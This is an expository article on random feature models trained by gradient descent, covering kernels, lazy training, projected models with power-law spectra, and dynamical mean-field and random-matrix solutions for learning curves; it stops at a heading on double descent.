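# Random feature models trained by gradient descent: what they explain about neural network learning curves, and where they fail

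## What is a random feature model, and why study it in place of a real network?

A random feature model is a machine-learning model that passes each input through a fixed set of randomly chosen functions, called features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. One way to build one is to take a two-layer neural network, set the first layer at random, and train only the second. Engineers first used random feature models to make predictions with little computation. Since about 2018, theorists have also studied them in place of neural networks, because the whole course of a random feature model's training can be calculated.

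Theorists want to calculate learning curves, which describe how a neural network's error falls during training and how it depends on the size of the network and the number of examples. These relationships are often very regular, and developers of large models rely on them to decide how big a model to build and how long to train it. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, list several of these regularities and point out that linear models show them too. This is the main reason to study such a simple model. If a model with frozen features reproduces a behaviour, then learned features are not necessary for that behaviour, even if real networks produce it differently.

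### Freezing the inner layer

Take a network that turns an input x (a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image) into a single output:

f(x) = Σ_j w_j σ(v_j·x), with j running from 1 to N.

Each of the N hidden neurons multiplies the input by its own inner weights v_j, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function σ. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outer weight w_j and adds these up to get the output. Ordinary training adjusts both sets of weights. Since the inner weights are inside σ and the outer weights multiply the result, the error is a complicated function of both sets, with saddle points and possibly many local minima.

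In a random feature model, we draw the inner weights v_j at random and freeze them. For a given input x, σ(v_j·x) is then a number φ_j(x) that training cannot change, and f(x) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(x). This function is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the weights w_j, which are the only quantities left to adjust. Finding them is linear regression, like fitting a line through a cloud of points but with N slopes instead of one.

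The training loss is the average squared difference between f(x) and the correct answer y over the P training examples. The test loss is the same average over fresh examples. With frozen features the training loss is a quadratic function of the weights, so its graph is a bowl with no false bottoms. Gradient descent walks down this bowl by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction of steepest descent. In the limit of very small steps it becomes gradient flow, a smooth motion in continuous time:

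dw_j/dt = (1/P) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ)) φ_j(x_μ),

where μ runs over the training examples and the unit of time absorbs a factor of 2. A weight keeps moving for as long as its feature correlates with the remaining error.

When there are more features than examples, many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient flow that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Statisticians often control the size of the weights more directly by adding a ridge penalty, a constant times Σ_j w_j², to the training loss. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, study the frozen two-layer network with this penalty. They explain that letting the penalty shrink to zero gives the endpoint of gradient flow, and that a positive penalty corresponds roughly to stopping gradient flow early.

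### Kernels, and why some things take longer to learn

It is possible to rewrite gradient flow so that the weights disappear from view. Divide f by √N, which keeps it at a moderate size as neurons are added, and work out how fast the prediction at an input x changes:

df(x)/dt = (1/P) Σ_μ K(x, x_μ) (y_μ − f(x_μ)), where K(x, x') = (1/N) Σ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x').

The function K is the kernel. It measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their features, and it determines how much an error at one training example changes the prediction at another input. If the features are ReLU neurons with standard normal inner weights and the inputs have length one, then as N grows, K converges to ((π − θ) cos θ + sin θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. This limit equals 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for inputs at right angles, and 0 for opposite ones.

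A kernel K and a distribution of inputs determine a set of eigenfunctions e_k, each with an eigenvalue λ_k. The kernel only rescales an eigenfunction, in the sense that averaging K(x, x') e_k(x') over the inputs x' gives λ_k e_k(x). Eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with one another, and with unlimited data gradient flow acts on each of them separately, so the part of the error along e_k shrinks as e^(−λ_k t).

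For example, if there are two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and the target (the function that generates the correct answers) has half its power in each, the test loss starts at 1. At t = 1, the error is 37% of its initial size along the first direction and 90% along the second. Squaring and adding the errors gives a test loss of 0.48. By t = 10, the first error is almost zero and the second has fallen to 37%, which leaves a loss of 0.07. The loss falls quickly and then slowly because the model learns the two directions at different rates, which stay fixed throughout training.

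Early stopping resembles a ridge penalty, as the same example shows. With a penalty of strength δ, the model learns a fraction λ/(λ + δ) of each direction. For δ = 1/3, the fractions are 75% and 23%. Stopping gradient flow at t = 3 gives 95% and 26%. In both cases, the model learns much more of the direction with the large eigenvalue.

### From a computing trick to a theory of wide networks

Rahimi and Recht proposed random features in 2007, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, to save computing time. Kernel methods were accurate, but they used a table of K for every pair of training examples, and training on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation. Rahimi and Recht started from the kernel they wanted and looked for random functions whose products average to it. For the widely used Gaussian kernel, cosine waves with random directions, frequencies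 and phases work. They ran ridge regression on a few hundred such functions. On a census dataset of 18,000 examples, 500 cosine and sine pairs gave an error of 5% in 36 seconds, against 9% in 13 minutes for an exact kernel method. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, cosines gave an error of 11.6%, but a second kind of random feature, built from random grids, matched the exact method's 2.2% and took 25 minutes instead of 44 hours.

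None of this was a theory of neural networks. The connection came from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For any network with parameters θ_p, consider the derivatives ∂f(x)/∂θ_p, which measure how much the output at x changes when one parameter moves slightly. Put these derivatives in the place of the features, and the equation for df(x)/dt above holds again, now with

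K(x, x') = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x')/∂θ_p).

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The derivatives never change in a random feature model, so the kernel is constant, but in a real network they depend on the current parameters, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. Each neuron changes less as the layer widens, but the many small changes are together enough for the network to learn.

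Their experiments show networks approaching the limit as width increases. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network of width 500 had visibly grown, while at width 10,000 it had hardly changed. On 512 images of handwritten digits, the three largest eigenvalues of a wide network's kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network should learn along the first direction about 42 times as fast as along the second. They then gave networks a target that differed from the starting function only along the second direction. Wider networks followed the predicted exponential decay along that direction more closely. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) traces a resurgence of research on kernel regression to such results.

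### Lazy training and feature learning

A network doesn't need infinite width to train like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation to the network around its starting parameters. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) compared the two. They always train alike for the first few steps. Training is called lazy when they stay close until it ends.

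Lazy training results from the scale of the network's output. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, a tiny movement of the parameters is enough to reach the correct answers, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a tiny movement. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed stretch of training, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α, and the network's outputs differ from those of its linearisation by the same order. The usual conventions for initialising weights implicitly increase this scale as the network gets wider. A two-layer network with N hidden neurons becomes lazy as N grows if the sum over neurons is multiplied by 1/√N, but with a factor of 1/N it does not, and its neurons keep moving at any width.

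In feature learning, by contrast, the internal features change to suit the task, and the NTK changes with them. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, use movement of the NTK as their working definition of feature learning. They acknowledge that other definitions are possible, but say this one is at least a necessary condition. Successful networks usually learn features in practice, so the lazy regime is an idealisation that does not describe ordinary deep learning.

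A lazy network also differs slightly from a network with a frozen inner layer. In a lazy two-layer network the inner weights move a little, and that movement contributes to learning. Chizat and colleagues show that the network's NTK is a sum of two random feature kernels, one for each layer. Freezing the inner layer leaves only the output layer's kernel. Both models are linear in their trained weights, with features fixed by the random starting weights. In deeper networks the features are still fixed, but they are no longer independent random draws, which makes the next step harder to justify than it looks.

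### A finite network as a random projection

Studying the effect of model size requires a description of how a finite network differs from an infinitely wide one. Let the base features ψ_1(x), ψ_2(x), …, ψ_M(x) be the eigenfunctions of the infinitely wide network's NTK, scaled so that the average of ψ_k² equals the eigenvalue λ_k. M is infinite in principle and very large in calculations. The target is a weighted sum of these features, y(x) = Σ_k c_k ψ_k(x), possibly with noise added.

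The base features form a complete set: a weighted sum of them can represent any square-integrable function of the input. That includes each of the N features of a finite lazy network. Write the weights of these sums as the rows of a matrix A, with N rows and M columns. The finite network's features are then Aψ(x), and the function it learns is

f(x) = w·Aψ(x)/√N.

Training adjusts w and keeps A fixed. Leaving noise aside, the test loss is Σ_k λ_k (c_k − u_k)², where u = Aᵀw/√N contains the model's effective weights on the base features. With only N adjustable numbers, u cannot reach every point in M-dimensional space, so a small model generally cannot learn part of the target, however long it trains. N is the number of trainable weights, which corresponds to the number of neurons if only the output layer learns, or to the total number of parameters in a fully lazy network.

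The description so far applies to any finite lazy network whose features are combinations of the base features. Bordelon and colleagues then assume that the entries of A are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. They chose this because it makes the mathematics tractable and gives the correct limit, since AᵀA/N approaches the identity matrix as N grows and the finite kernel then approaches the infinite one. They say the form of A for an actual network is "generally not known".

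The assumption is partly true for the two-layer network with a frozen inner layer. Independent neurons give independent rows, and different entries in the same row are uncorrelated, with mean square one. But entries in the same row are not independent, because a single draw of v_j fixes the entire row, and their means need not be zero. There is some evidence that such discrepancies can have no effect on the test loss when the system is large. Mei and Montanari analysed the real nonlinear features, for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and found a model with purely Gaussian features that has the same test loss in the limit of large systems. No such guarantee covers a deep network trained on photographs, so there the random A is a modelling choice that has to be judged by its predictions.

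### Three exponents

The equations work for any eigenvalues and any target, but most papers assume power laws because measured NTK spectra of networks on realistic data look roughly like them. If we number the eigenfunctions from the largest eigenvalue down, two exponents then describe the problem.

The spectral exponent b fixes how fast the eigenvalues fall: λ_k is proportional to k^(−b). A large b means that later directions are very slow to learn. The task exponent a fixes how the target's power spreads over the directions: the share of the k-th, λ_k c_k², is proportional to k^(−a). A large a means that little of the target lies in the slow directions. The two combine into the time exponent, also known as the source exponent,

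s = (a − 1)/b,

which is the power with which the test loss falls in training time when model size and data are unlimited. For a residual convolutional network (a standard image model) that separates animate from inanimate objects in a large set of small images, Bordelon and colleagues measured b ≈ 2.0 and a − 1 ≈ 0.15 from the NTK at the start of training. That makes s about 0.075. In the lazy regime, doubling the training time of such a model would lower its loss by only about 5%.

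Tasks are easy when s is above 1 and hard when s is below 1. The squared norm of the target in the kernel's function space is Σ_k c_k², the sum of the squared weights needed to build the target from the base features. Under the power laws, c_k² is proportional to k^(b−a), so the sum is finite when a − b exceeds 1, which is the same as s > 1. When s is below 1, the sum diverges, and the model can still approximate the target as closely as one likes, but only with ever larger weights. Classical theory of kernel methods often assumes a finite norm, but Bordelon and colleagues hold that hard tasks are more typical of real datasets. The image task above is an example of a hard task.

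Papers on this subject use the same Greek letters for different things. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies essentially the same projected model, with a Gaussian matrix W in the role of A, but defines α and β through the sizes of the data coordinates and the target weights, not through their squares. The conversion is as follows.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Bordelon and colleagues, *A Dynamical Model* | Bordelon and colleagues, *How Feature Learning* | Paquette and colleagues |
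|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral exponent | b | b | α | 2α |
| Task exponent | a | a | 1 + αβ | 2α + 2β |
| Time exponent | s | (a − 1)/b | β | 1 + (2β − 1)/(2α) |
| Hard task | s < 1 | a − 1 < b | β < 1 | β < 1/2 |
| Model size | N | N | N | d |
| Base features | M | M | M | v |
| Training steps | t | t | t | r |

In *A Dynamical Model* the letter α also appears, but there it stands for P/M, the number of training examples per base feature.

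### What "solvable" means

Theorists call a model solvable when they can calculate its loss curve from equations without training it. For a random feature model, the equations take the eigenvalues λ_k, the target weights c_k, the noise level, and the sizes N and P, and give the training and test loss at every time t. The solution is usually a small set of equations rather than a single formula, and a computer can solve them with far less computation than it takes to train a large model many times.

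Two properties make this possible. First, training is linear, so the weights can be solved for explicitly at any time, given the data and the matrix A. Second, in a large system, different random draws of the data and A give nearly the same loss curve, with a variance between draws that shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/P. A few averages then determine the loss. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) reviews the method for finding these averages. Physicists developed it for disordered magnets, and ecologists use it for large communities of interacting species, which have much the same mathematical structure.

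Earlier solutions of random feature models, such as Mei and Montanari's formulas, mostly covered the end of training, where ridge regression gives the weights directly. Newer work also describes the course of training, so it can address questions about how long to train. Paquette and colleagues, for instance, compared their equations with simulated training for models of 200 to 12,800 parameters and found that the curves coincide. To derive the equations, they replaced a function of the random matrix with a deterministic approximation. The agreement rests partly on numerical evidence, because they left it to others to prove that the approximation is accurate enough for this purpose.

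## How can the whole course of training be calculated?

The same equation describes every run of gradient flow on a random feature model. To get the loss curve, theorists look for the typical solution of this equation over random draws of the data and the projection matrix A.

### The error vector

Let v be the list of M differences v_k = c_k − u_k between the target's weights on the base features and the model's effective weights. Without label noise, the model's error on an input x is v·ψ(x), and the test loss is Σ_k λ_k v_k². Put the base features of the training examples into a matrix Ψ, with one row for each of the P examples and M columns. Gradient flow changes the trained weights at the rate dw/dt = A(ΨᵀΨ/P)v/√N. Since the effective weights are u = Aᵀw/√N, the error vector obeys

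dv/dt = −(AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/P) v,

and it starts at v = c if the trained weights start at zero. Bordelon and colleagues build their theory on this equation, which holds exactly for a model of any size.

The two random matrices, Ψ and A, limit learning in different ways. The data affect training only through ΨᵀΨ/P, which approaches a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ_k as P grows. If P is smaller than M, some error vectors produce no error on any of the P examples, so training cannot correct them. The model affects training only through AᵀA/N, which approaches the identity matrix as N grows. Training can move v only along combinations of the N rows of A, so if N is smaller than M, part of v never changes. When N and P are both infinite, each direction of v decays exponentially at its own rate λ_k.

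An example with two base features shows how alike the two limits are. Let both eigenvalues be 1 and let the target be c = (1, 0). Suppose first that the model has unlimited data but only one feature, with A = (1, 1). Then dv/dt = −(v_1 + v_2)(1, 1), so the sum v_1 + v_2 decays to zero while the difference v_1 − v_2 stays at 1. Training ends at v = (½, −½), and the loss has fallen from 1 to ½. The model has learned half of the correct weight on the first base feature and has put an equal weight on the second, which the target does not use. Now suppose the model has unlimited features but only one training example, on which both base features equal 1. The equation for v is the same, so the outcome is too.

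When N and P are both finite, the two matrices multiply each other, and the product of two symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that if the combined matrix were symmetric, and the base features all had the same eigenvalue, the matrix's eigenvalues alone would determine the typical loss curve. Without that symmetry, the test loss can rise during training even when the labels contain no noise, and a theory of the loss needs more than the distribution of eigenvalues.

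### Adding one variable to a large system

The equation is hard to solve for a typical draw of the random matrices because they make all the entries of v influence one another. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces the whole system with an equation for a single typical entry, plus a few averages that represent the other entries. One way to derive it is the cavity argument, in which we add one variable to the system, then track its effect on the others and their effect back on it.

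Bordelon and Pehlevan introduce the argument with a simpler system of n variables,

dh_i/dt = −(1/√n) Σ_j S_ij h_j + g_i(t).

Here S is a symmetric matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and g_i(t) is an external force that is set to zero at the end of the calculation.

We now add a variable h_0, coupled to the others by new random numbers s_1, …, s_n. This adds −s_i h_0(t)/√n to the equation for each h_i, a small term that slightly changes h_i at all later times. The changed variables in turn affect h_0 through its equation, dh_0/dt = −(1/√n) Σ_i s_i h_i(t). This sum has two parts.

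One part is what the old variables would have contributed had h_0 never disturbed them. The undisturbed h_i do not depend on the new numbers s_i, so this part is a sum of many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it behaves like Gaussian noise. Its covariance between two times is the correlation function

C(t, t') = (1/n) Σ_i h_i(t) h_i(t').

The other part is an echo of h_0's own past. At an earlier time t', h_0 pushed every h_j with strength s_j/√n. The push spread through the system, and each h_i carried some of it back with strength s_i/√n. When these contributions are added up, the products s_i s_j with different i and j cancel on average, while the squares s_i² average to one. That leaves the response function

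R(t, t') = (1/n) Σ_i ∂h_i(t)/∂g_i(t'),

which is how much a variable changes at time t, on average, after a small push to the same variable at time t'. In a large system the law of large numbers makes this nearly the same for every random draw. The added variable therefore obeys

dh_0/dt = ξ(t) + ∫ R(t, t') h_0(t') dt',

where the integral runs over earlier times t' and ξ is Gaussian noise with covariance C. The first term is noise and the second is memory.

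The equation still contains two unknown functions, C and R. Because the added variable is no different from the others, C must equal the average of h_0(t)h_0(t') over the noise, and R must equal the average response of h_0 to a push. These two requirements close the system of equations, which no longer contains n. In this example, the Fourier transform of R satisfies the quadratic equation iωR = 1 + R². Its solution determines the distribution of the eigenvalues of S/√n, which is Wigner's semicircle between −2 and 2. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that this distribution agrees with the eigenvalues of a random matrix with 8,000 rows. They also derive the same equations with a path integral, which averages over the random matrix first and then keeps the values of C and R that dominate when n is large.

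### From one variable to the loss curve

In the random feature model, A and Ψ each appear twice in the equation for v. Bordelon and colleagues split the equation into steps that contain one matrix each:

v¹ = Ψv, v² = Ψᵀv¹/P, v³ = Av², v⁴ = Aᵀv³/N, dv/dt = −v⁴.

The vector v¹ contains the errors on the P training examples (plus any label noise). The vector v² is the gradient over the M base features, v³ is the corresponding gradient over the N trained weights, and v⁴ is the resulting movement. The next step in the cavity argument is to add one base feature, one training example and one model feature in turn. Each addition produces a noise term and a memory term.

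The result for an added training example is the easiest to interpret. Its noise term is the error that the model would make on the example if it had never trained on it. This term has covariance C_0(t, t') = Σ_k λ_k v_k(t) v_k(t'), the same as the errors on fresh examples. The memory term is the correction from having trained on the example. It has a factor of 1/P, since one example among many has little influence, but it accumulates over time. The test loss is C_0(t, t), plus the variance of any label noise. The training loss is C_1(t, t), where C_1 is the correlation function of v¹. The memory term therefore accounts for the whole gap between the two losses.

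Two response functions are enough to describe learning on average. R_1 is the response of the error on a training example to an earlier push to that same error, and R_3 is the same quantity for an entry of v³. Since A and Ψ stay fixed during training, both depend only on the time that has passed since the push. A Fourier transform then turns the memory integrals into products. High frequencies ω describe early training and low frequencies describe late training. For every ω,

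R_1 = 1 − (1/P) Σ_k λ_k R_1R_3/(iω + λ_k R_1R_3),

R_3 = 1 − (1/N) Σ_k λ_k R_1R_3/(iω + λ_k R_1R_3).

These are two equations for two unknown numbers, and they give the transfer function of each direction,

H_k(ω) = 1/(iω + λ_k R_1R_3).

After the transformation from frequency back to time, H_k(t) is the fraction of the target's k-th weight that the model has not yet learned, averaged over random draws. If N and P are unlimited, R_1 and R_3 both equal 1, and H_k(t) is e^(−λ_k t). Otherwise, the product R_1R_3 scales the learning rate of every direction by a factor that depends on frequency, and therefore on how long training has lasted. Exchanging N and P exchanges R_1 and R_3, so H_k stays the same. A model with 100 features and 1,000 examples therefore learns each direction at the same average rate as a model with 1,000 features and 100 examples.

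The equations also give the amount the model learns if training never stops. As ω goes to zero, R_1R_3 shrinks in proportion to iω, and the learned fraction of direction k approaches λ_k/(λ_k + δ) for some constant δ. This is the fraction that a model with unlimited features and data would learn under a ridge penalty of strength δ. If N or P is below M, δ is the value that makes the learned fractions add up to the smaller of N and P. For example, suppose that λ_k = 1/k², M is infinite, and the model has 100 features and far more data. Then δ is about 0.00024, and the model eventually learns about 98% of the tenth direction, half of the 64th and 9% of the 200th.

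The loss is an average of squared errors, so it also depends on how much the errors vary around their mean. For that, the theory uses the correlation functions. They depend on two separate times and so need two frequencies, ω and ω'. Leaving label noise aside,

C_0(ω, ω') = Σ_k λ_k H_k(ω)H_k(ω') [c_k² + C_3(ω, ω')/N + λ_k R_3(ω)R_3(ω') C_1(ω, ω')/P].

The first term in the brackets comes from the target, the second from the randomness of A, and the third from the randomness of the training sample. C_1 and C_3, the correlation functions of v¹ and v³, depend on C_0 and on a fourth function, C_2. This gives four linear equations in four unknowns for each pair of frequencies. The procedure is to solve for R_1 and R_3 at every frequency, compute the H_k, solve the linear equations for every pair of frequencies, and transform C_0 back to the time domain. Setting both times equal to t gives the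 test loss at t.

### Equal eigenvalues

The calculation becomes much shorter if all M base features have the same eigenvalue, λ_k = 1. Write α = P/M and ν = N/M. The sums over k now have M identical terms, and a single transfer function H describes every direction. Each term equals 1 − iωH. With the abbreviation z = 1 − iωH, the equations for the response functions become R_1 = 1 − z/α and R_3 = 1 − z/ν. Substituting these into the definition of H gives the cubic equation that Bordelon and Pehlevan derive. In terms of z it reads

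iωz = (1 − z)(1 − z/α)(1 − z/ν).

z is the Fourier transform of the speed of learning, −dH/dt, so its value at ω = 0 is the total fraction that the model learns. Of the cubic's three solutions, the right one is close to 1/(iω) at high frequencies, because the model has learned nothing at the start. As the frequency falls to zero, it approaches the smallest of 1, α and ν. The average learned fraction at the end of training is therefore the smallest of M, P and N, divided by M. When N = P and both are below M, two of the three solutions meet at zero frequency, which is connected with the peak in the final test loss near the interpolation threshold.

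Known results follow as special cases. If N is infinite, the last factor disappears and a quadratic equation remains. Its solution encodes the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard eigenvalue distribution for the covariance matrix of a random sample. If P is also infinite, z = 1/(1 + iω) and H(t) = e^(−t).

Once H is known, the test loss needs only one more formula. For a target with Σ_k c_k² = 1 and no label noise, C_0(ω, ω') = H(ω)H(ω')/(1 − Γ), where

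Γ = zz' [1/α + 1/ν + (1 − z − z')/(αν)]

and z' is the value of z at ω'. The numerator is the contribution of the average error. Dividing by 1 − Γ adds the variation due to the random data and the random features, and if both are unlimited, Γ is zero.

### The random-matrix route

Bodin and Macris (2021) had already solved the time course of a random feature model with a different calculation, in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*. They studied a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation function σ and frozen Gaussian inner weights. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with D entries, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The training loss may include a ridge penalty, and the outer weights may start at random values instead of zero.

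Their first step separates time from randomness. Let Z be the matrix of the N features on the P training examples. Gradient flow multiplies every eigenvector of ZᵀZ/N by an exponential of its eigenvalue. A contour integral, taken in the complex plane along a loop around all the eigenvalues, expresses the loss through these exponentials and the resolvent (ZᵀZ/N − z)⁻¹, where z is now a point on the loop. The exponentials contain the time but nothing random, and the resolvent is random but does not change with time. The calculation then reduces to finding the typical values of several traces of products and inverses of random matrices. (The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.)

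To find them, Bodin and Macris use a linear pencil, a large block matrix whose entries are random matrices and multiples of the identity, arranged so that its inverse contains the desired expressions among its blocks. For example, the block matrix with rows (δI, Xᵀ) and (−X, I) contains X only linearly, but the upper left block of its inverse is (δI + XᵀX)⁻¹. Bodin and Macris found a pencil of 13 by 13 blocks that contains every expression they needed. A result from free probability, a branch of random matrix theory, then replaces the huge matrix with a fixed-point equation for a 13 by 13 matrix of ordinary numbers. Because many of the entries are zero, only 39 of the 169 equations remain, and computer algebra reduces these to 10. One- and two-dimensional integrals over their solution give the loss at time t. *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model* (Bodin and Macris, 2022) rederives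 the result with a much smaller pencil.

The two methods have much in common. Both split products of random matrices into steps that are linear in each matrix, the pencil with blocks and DMFT with the vectors v¹ to v⁴. The Fourier transform of a linear system's response function is also the normalised trace of the system's resolvent. Bodin and Macris left the comparison with DMFT as an open problem. They noted that DMFT usually leads to integral equations that one has to solve numerically, and hoped that someone would connect these to their own algebraic equations. The Fourier solution of Bordelon and colleagues largely makes this connection for random feature models, since it turns the integral equations into algebraic ones at each frequency.

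The practical difference between them is in their assumptions. Bodin and Macris start from an actual activation function, but they assume that the inputs have no preferred directions and that the target is linear. Bordelon and colleagues assume a random A, which lets them use any eigenvalues and any target, including the power laws that matter for scaling.

### Noisy training, weight decay and fresh data

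The equations so far describe noiseless gradient flow on a fixed dataset. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) extends DMFT to Langevin training, which adds random noise to every weight throughout training. The temperature sets the strength of the noise, and the loss includes weight decay, which is the same as the ridge penalty. At zero temperature, the theory describes gradient flow, with or without weight decay. At a positive temperature, the distribution of the weights converges after a very long time to the Bayesian posterior for regression with the corresponding kernel. One set of equations therefore covers both gradient flow and Bayesian inference, which researchers had mostly treated separately.

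Kramp and colleagues again obtain an independent equation for each eigenfunction, with a noise term and a memory term that all the eigenfunctions share. The memory term corresponds to R_1. In the notation used here, weight decay of strength δ changes the equation for R_1 only by replacing iω with iω + δ in the denominators. This fits the rough equivalence between a ridge penalty and early stopping, since both keep the model away from the lowest frequencies. In their simulations, the average error along individual eigenfunctions follows the predicted curves.

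This generality depends on the model and the target sharing exactly the same features. The theory has no projection A and therefore no R_3, so it cannot describe a model that is too small for its task. Kramp and colleagues thus extend the theory of data and time, but studying model size still requires the equations of Bordelon and colleagues or of Bodin and Macris.

One-pass SGD also changes the equations, because the model never sees an example twice. There is no memory of past examples, so R_1 drops out. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that noise replaces it, independent from step to step and with a variance proportional to 1/B. The matrix A stays the same at every step, so R_3 is still there and the noise from A remains correlated over time. Paquette and colleagues describe the same kind of training with a Volterra equation, an integral equation for the loss.

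### What is proved and what is not

Papers in this field often call their results exact, usually meaning that the formulas are correct in the limit of infinite size. Some of the steps used to derive that limit have not been proved.

The equation for v and the contour integral for given data and features are both plain algebra, and Bodin and Macris state the integral as a proposition. Mei and Montanari's formula for the test loss at the end of training with a ridge penalty is a theorem about the limit.

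The formulas for the loss at intermediate times are less rigorously established. Bodin and Macris assume that the random traces settle to fixed values in large systems, that these values depend smoothly enough on the complex variable, and that a simpler Gaussian matrix can replace the nonlinear features. They conjecture that the real loss converges to their formula, and support this with simulations. For the end of training, they compared their curves with averages over 10 simulated models with 5,000-dimensional inputs, and found an excellent match. They also conjecture that it makes no difference whether the size or the training time goes to infinity first. They did not find it obvious from the algebra that their formula for infinite time equals Mei and Montanari's.

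The DMFT equations are derived with methods from theoretical physics. The cavity argument drops terms that should vanish in a large system and assumes that C and R stop depending on the random draw. There are still good reasons to believe the result. The cavity argument and the path integral lead to the same equations, which reproduce known laws for random matrices. Bordelon and colleagues also recover the final losses that earlier authors had calculated without following training, which supports the exchange of limits that Bodin and Macris conjectured. A rigorous version of DMFT exists for a related class of problems. Bordelon and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Gerbelot and colleagues, which found that the theory holds there for any data matrix whose covariance has a bounded largest eigenvalue.

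### How large is large enough?

The DMFT equations are meant to be exact when N, P and M go to infinity together at fixed ratios. At finite size, the variance between draws is of order 1/N + 1/P, so raising both N and P from 100 to 10,000 should make the spread about ten times narrower. Even in the limit, only averages such as the training and test loss become predictable. The model's output on a particular input still depends on the draw, and the theory gives only its statistics.

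Power-law eigenvalues do not quite fit this limit. If λ_k falls faster than 1/k, the eigenvalues have a finite sum and a few of them dominate it. For λ_k = 1/k², the first eigenvalue alone makes up 61% of the total. The central limit theorem and the law of large numbers require many terms of similar size, which this sum lacks. Bordelon and colleagues therefore take M to infinity first and treat N and P as large but finite. The equations keep the same form but become approximate, and Bordelon and Pehlevan expect the approximation to improve as P grows. The scaling laws depend on this approximation, so the numerical evidence for it matters. In simulations with b = 1.25 and a = 1.5, Bordelon and colleagues found that the predicted curves agree with the measured losses over a range of model and dataset sizes.

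### Replacing real features by Gaussian ones

Both routes assume that only the features' covariance matters. This assumption, called Gaussian equivalence, holds if replacing the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance leaves the loss unchanged in the limit.

For the two-layer network, the replacement is explicit. Let g = v_j·x/√D be the input to a neuron, which is approximately a standard normal variable, and shift the activation function so that its mean is zero. Then Bodin and Macris replace

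σ(g) by μg + ν̃ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise that is independent of the input and of the weights. The coefficient μ is the average of gσ(g), and ν̃² is whatever remains of the variance of σ(g). For a ReLU, μ is 0.5 and ν̃ is about 0.30, so about 73% of the neuron's variance is linear in the input and the other 27% becomes noise. This may look like a strange thing to do, because the nonlinear part of a ReLU is a fixed function of g and is not random at all. It works because a dataset whose size is proportional to D is too small to reveal the nonlinear structure, which involves products of pairs of inputs, and there are about D²/2 of those.

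Bodin and Macris credit Pennington and Worah (2017), Péché (2019) and Hu and Lu (2022) with observing this principle and proving it under progressively weaker conditions. For the projected model, Bordelon and colleagues argue that the entries of A and Ψ need not be Gaussian. The cavity argument still applies unchanged if the entries are independent and their sums obey the central limit theorem, but real features are seldom independent.

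The covariance alone does not always determine the course of training. Suppose that each example switches on exactly one of M base features, with equal probability, and sets the others to zero. The average products of these features are the same as for independent Gaussian features with variance 1/M. Let the number of model features be unlimited and let the number of training examples P equal M. With Gaussian features, M examples determine all M weights, and gradient flow eventually learns a noiseless target completely. But about 37% of the switching features never appear in the training data, so the model learns nothing about their weights. If the target's power is spread evenly across the features, about 37% of the initial loss remains however long training continues. The cavity argument fails here because the central limit theorem requires a sum of many small terms, and each feature is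 active in only about one example. Data with many rarely active features are closer to this case than to the Gaussian one.

The replacement by a linear part plus noise also fails when the dataset grows faster than the input dimension. Bordelon and Pehlevan work this out for kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, with inputs spread evenly in all directions. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, grouped by degree. The number of polynomials of degree k is proportional to D^k, and each has an eigenvalue proportional to D^(−k). When P and t both grow like D^k, the model has already learned the lower degrees and is in the middle of learning degree k, while the higher degrees act as noise. With a dataset proportional to D, the model can therefore learn only the linear part of the target, as Bodin and Macris assume. With a dataset proportional to D², it can also learn the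 quadratic part, and a formula that counts that part as noise gives the wrong loss. For D = 100, there are 100 linear terms, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones, so 20,000 examples are already well past the linear stage. DMFT still works here, because it can be applied to each group of polynomials in turn. Bodin and Macris do not treat this case, but they remark that other scalings of this kind can add further descents to the loss curve.

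Bodin and Macris tested whether real data are close enough to the Gaussian picture by training a model to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their formulas came from a general Gaussian model, in which the target and the learner each receive their own linear transformation of the same Gaussian vector and only covariances affect the loss. The predictions matched the measured errors both at the end of training, over 20 runs, and during training, over 10 runs with 700 examples. They also captured the gradual growth of the double-descent peak. Images of digits are far from Gaussian, so the agreement is evidence that covariances can be enough to predict the error. But the dataset is easy and the model is linear in its trained weights, so the test does not show how well the formulas would work for a deep network, whose features change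 during training.

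## When do more features or longer training make the test loss worse?

Adding features to a random feature model can raise its test loss while the number of features, N, is below the number of training examples, P. The loss rises most steeply as N approaches P, then falls again as N grows beyond P. Longer training also raises the test loss in much the same circumstances, but the increase can take so long to appear that few people would train long enough to see it.

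### The double descent curve

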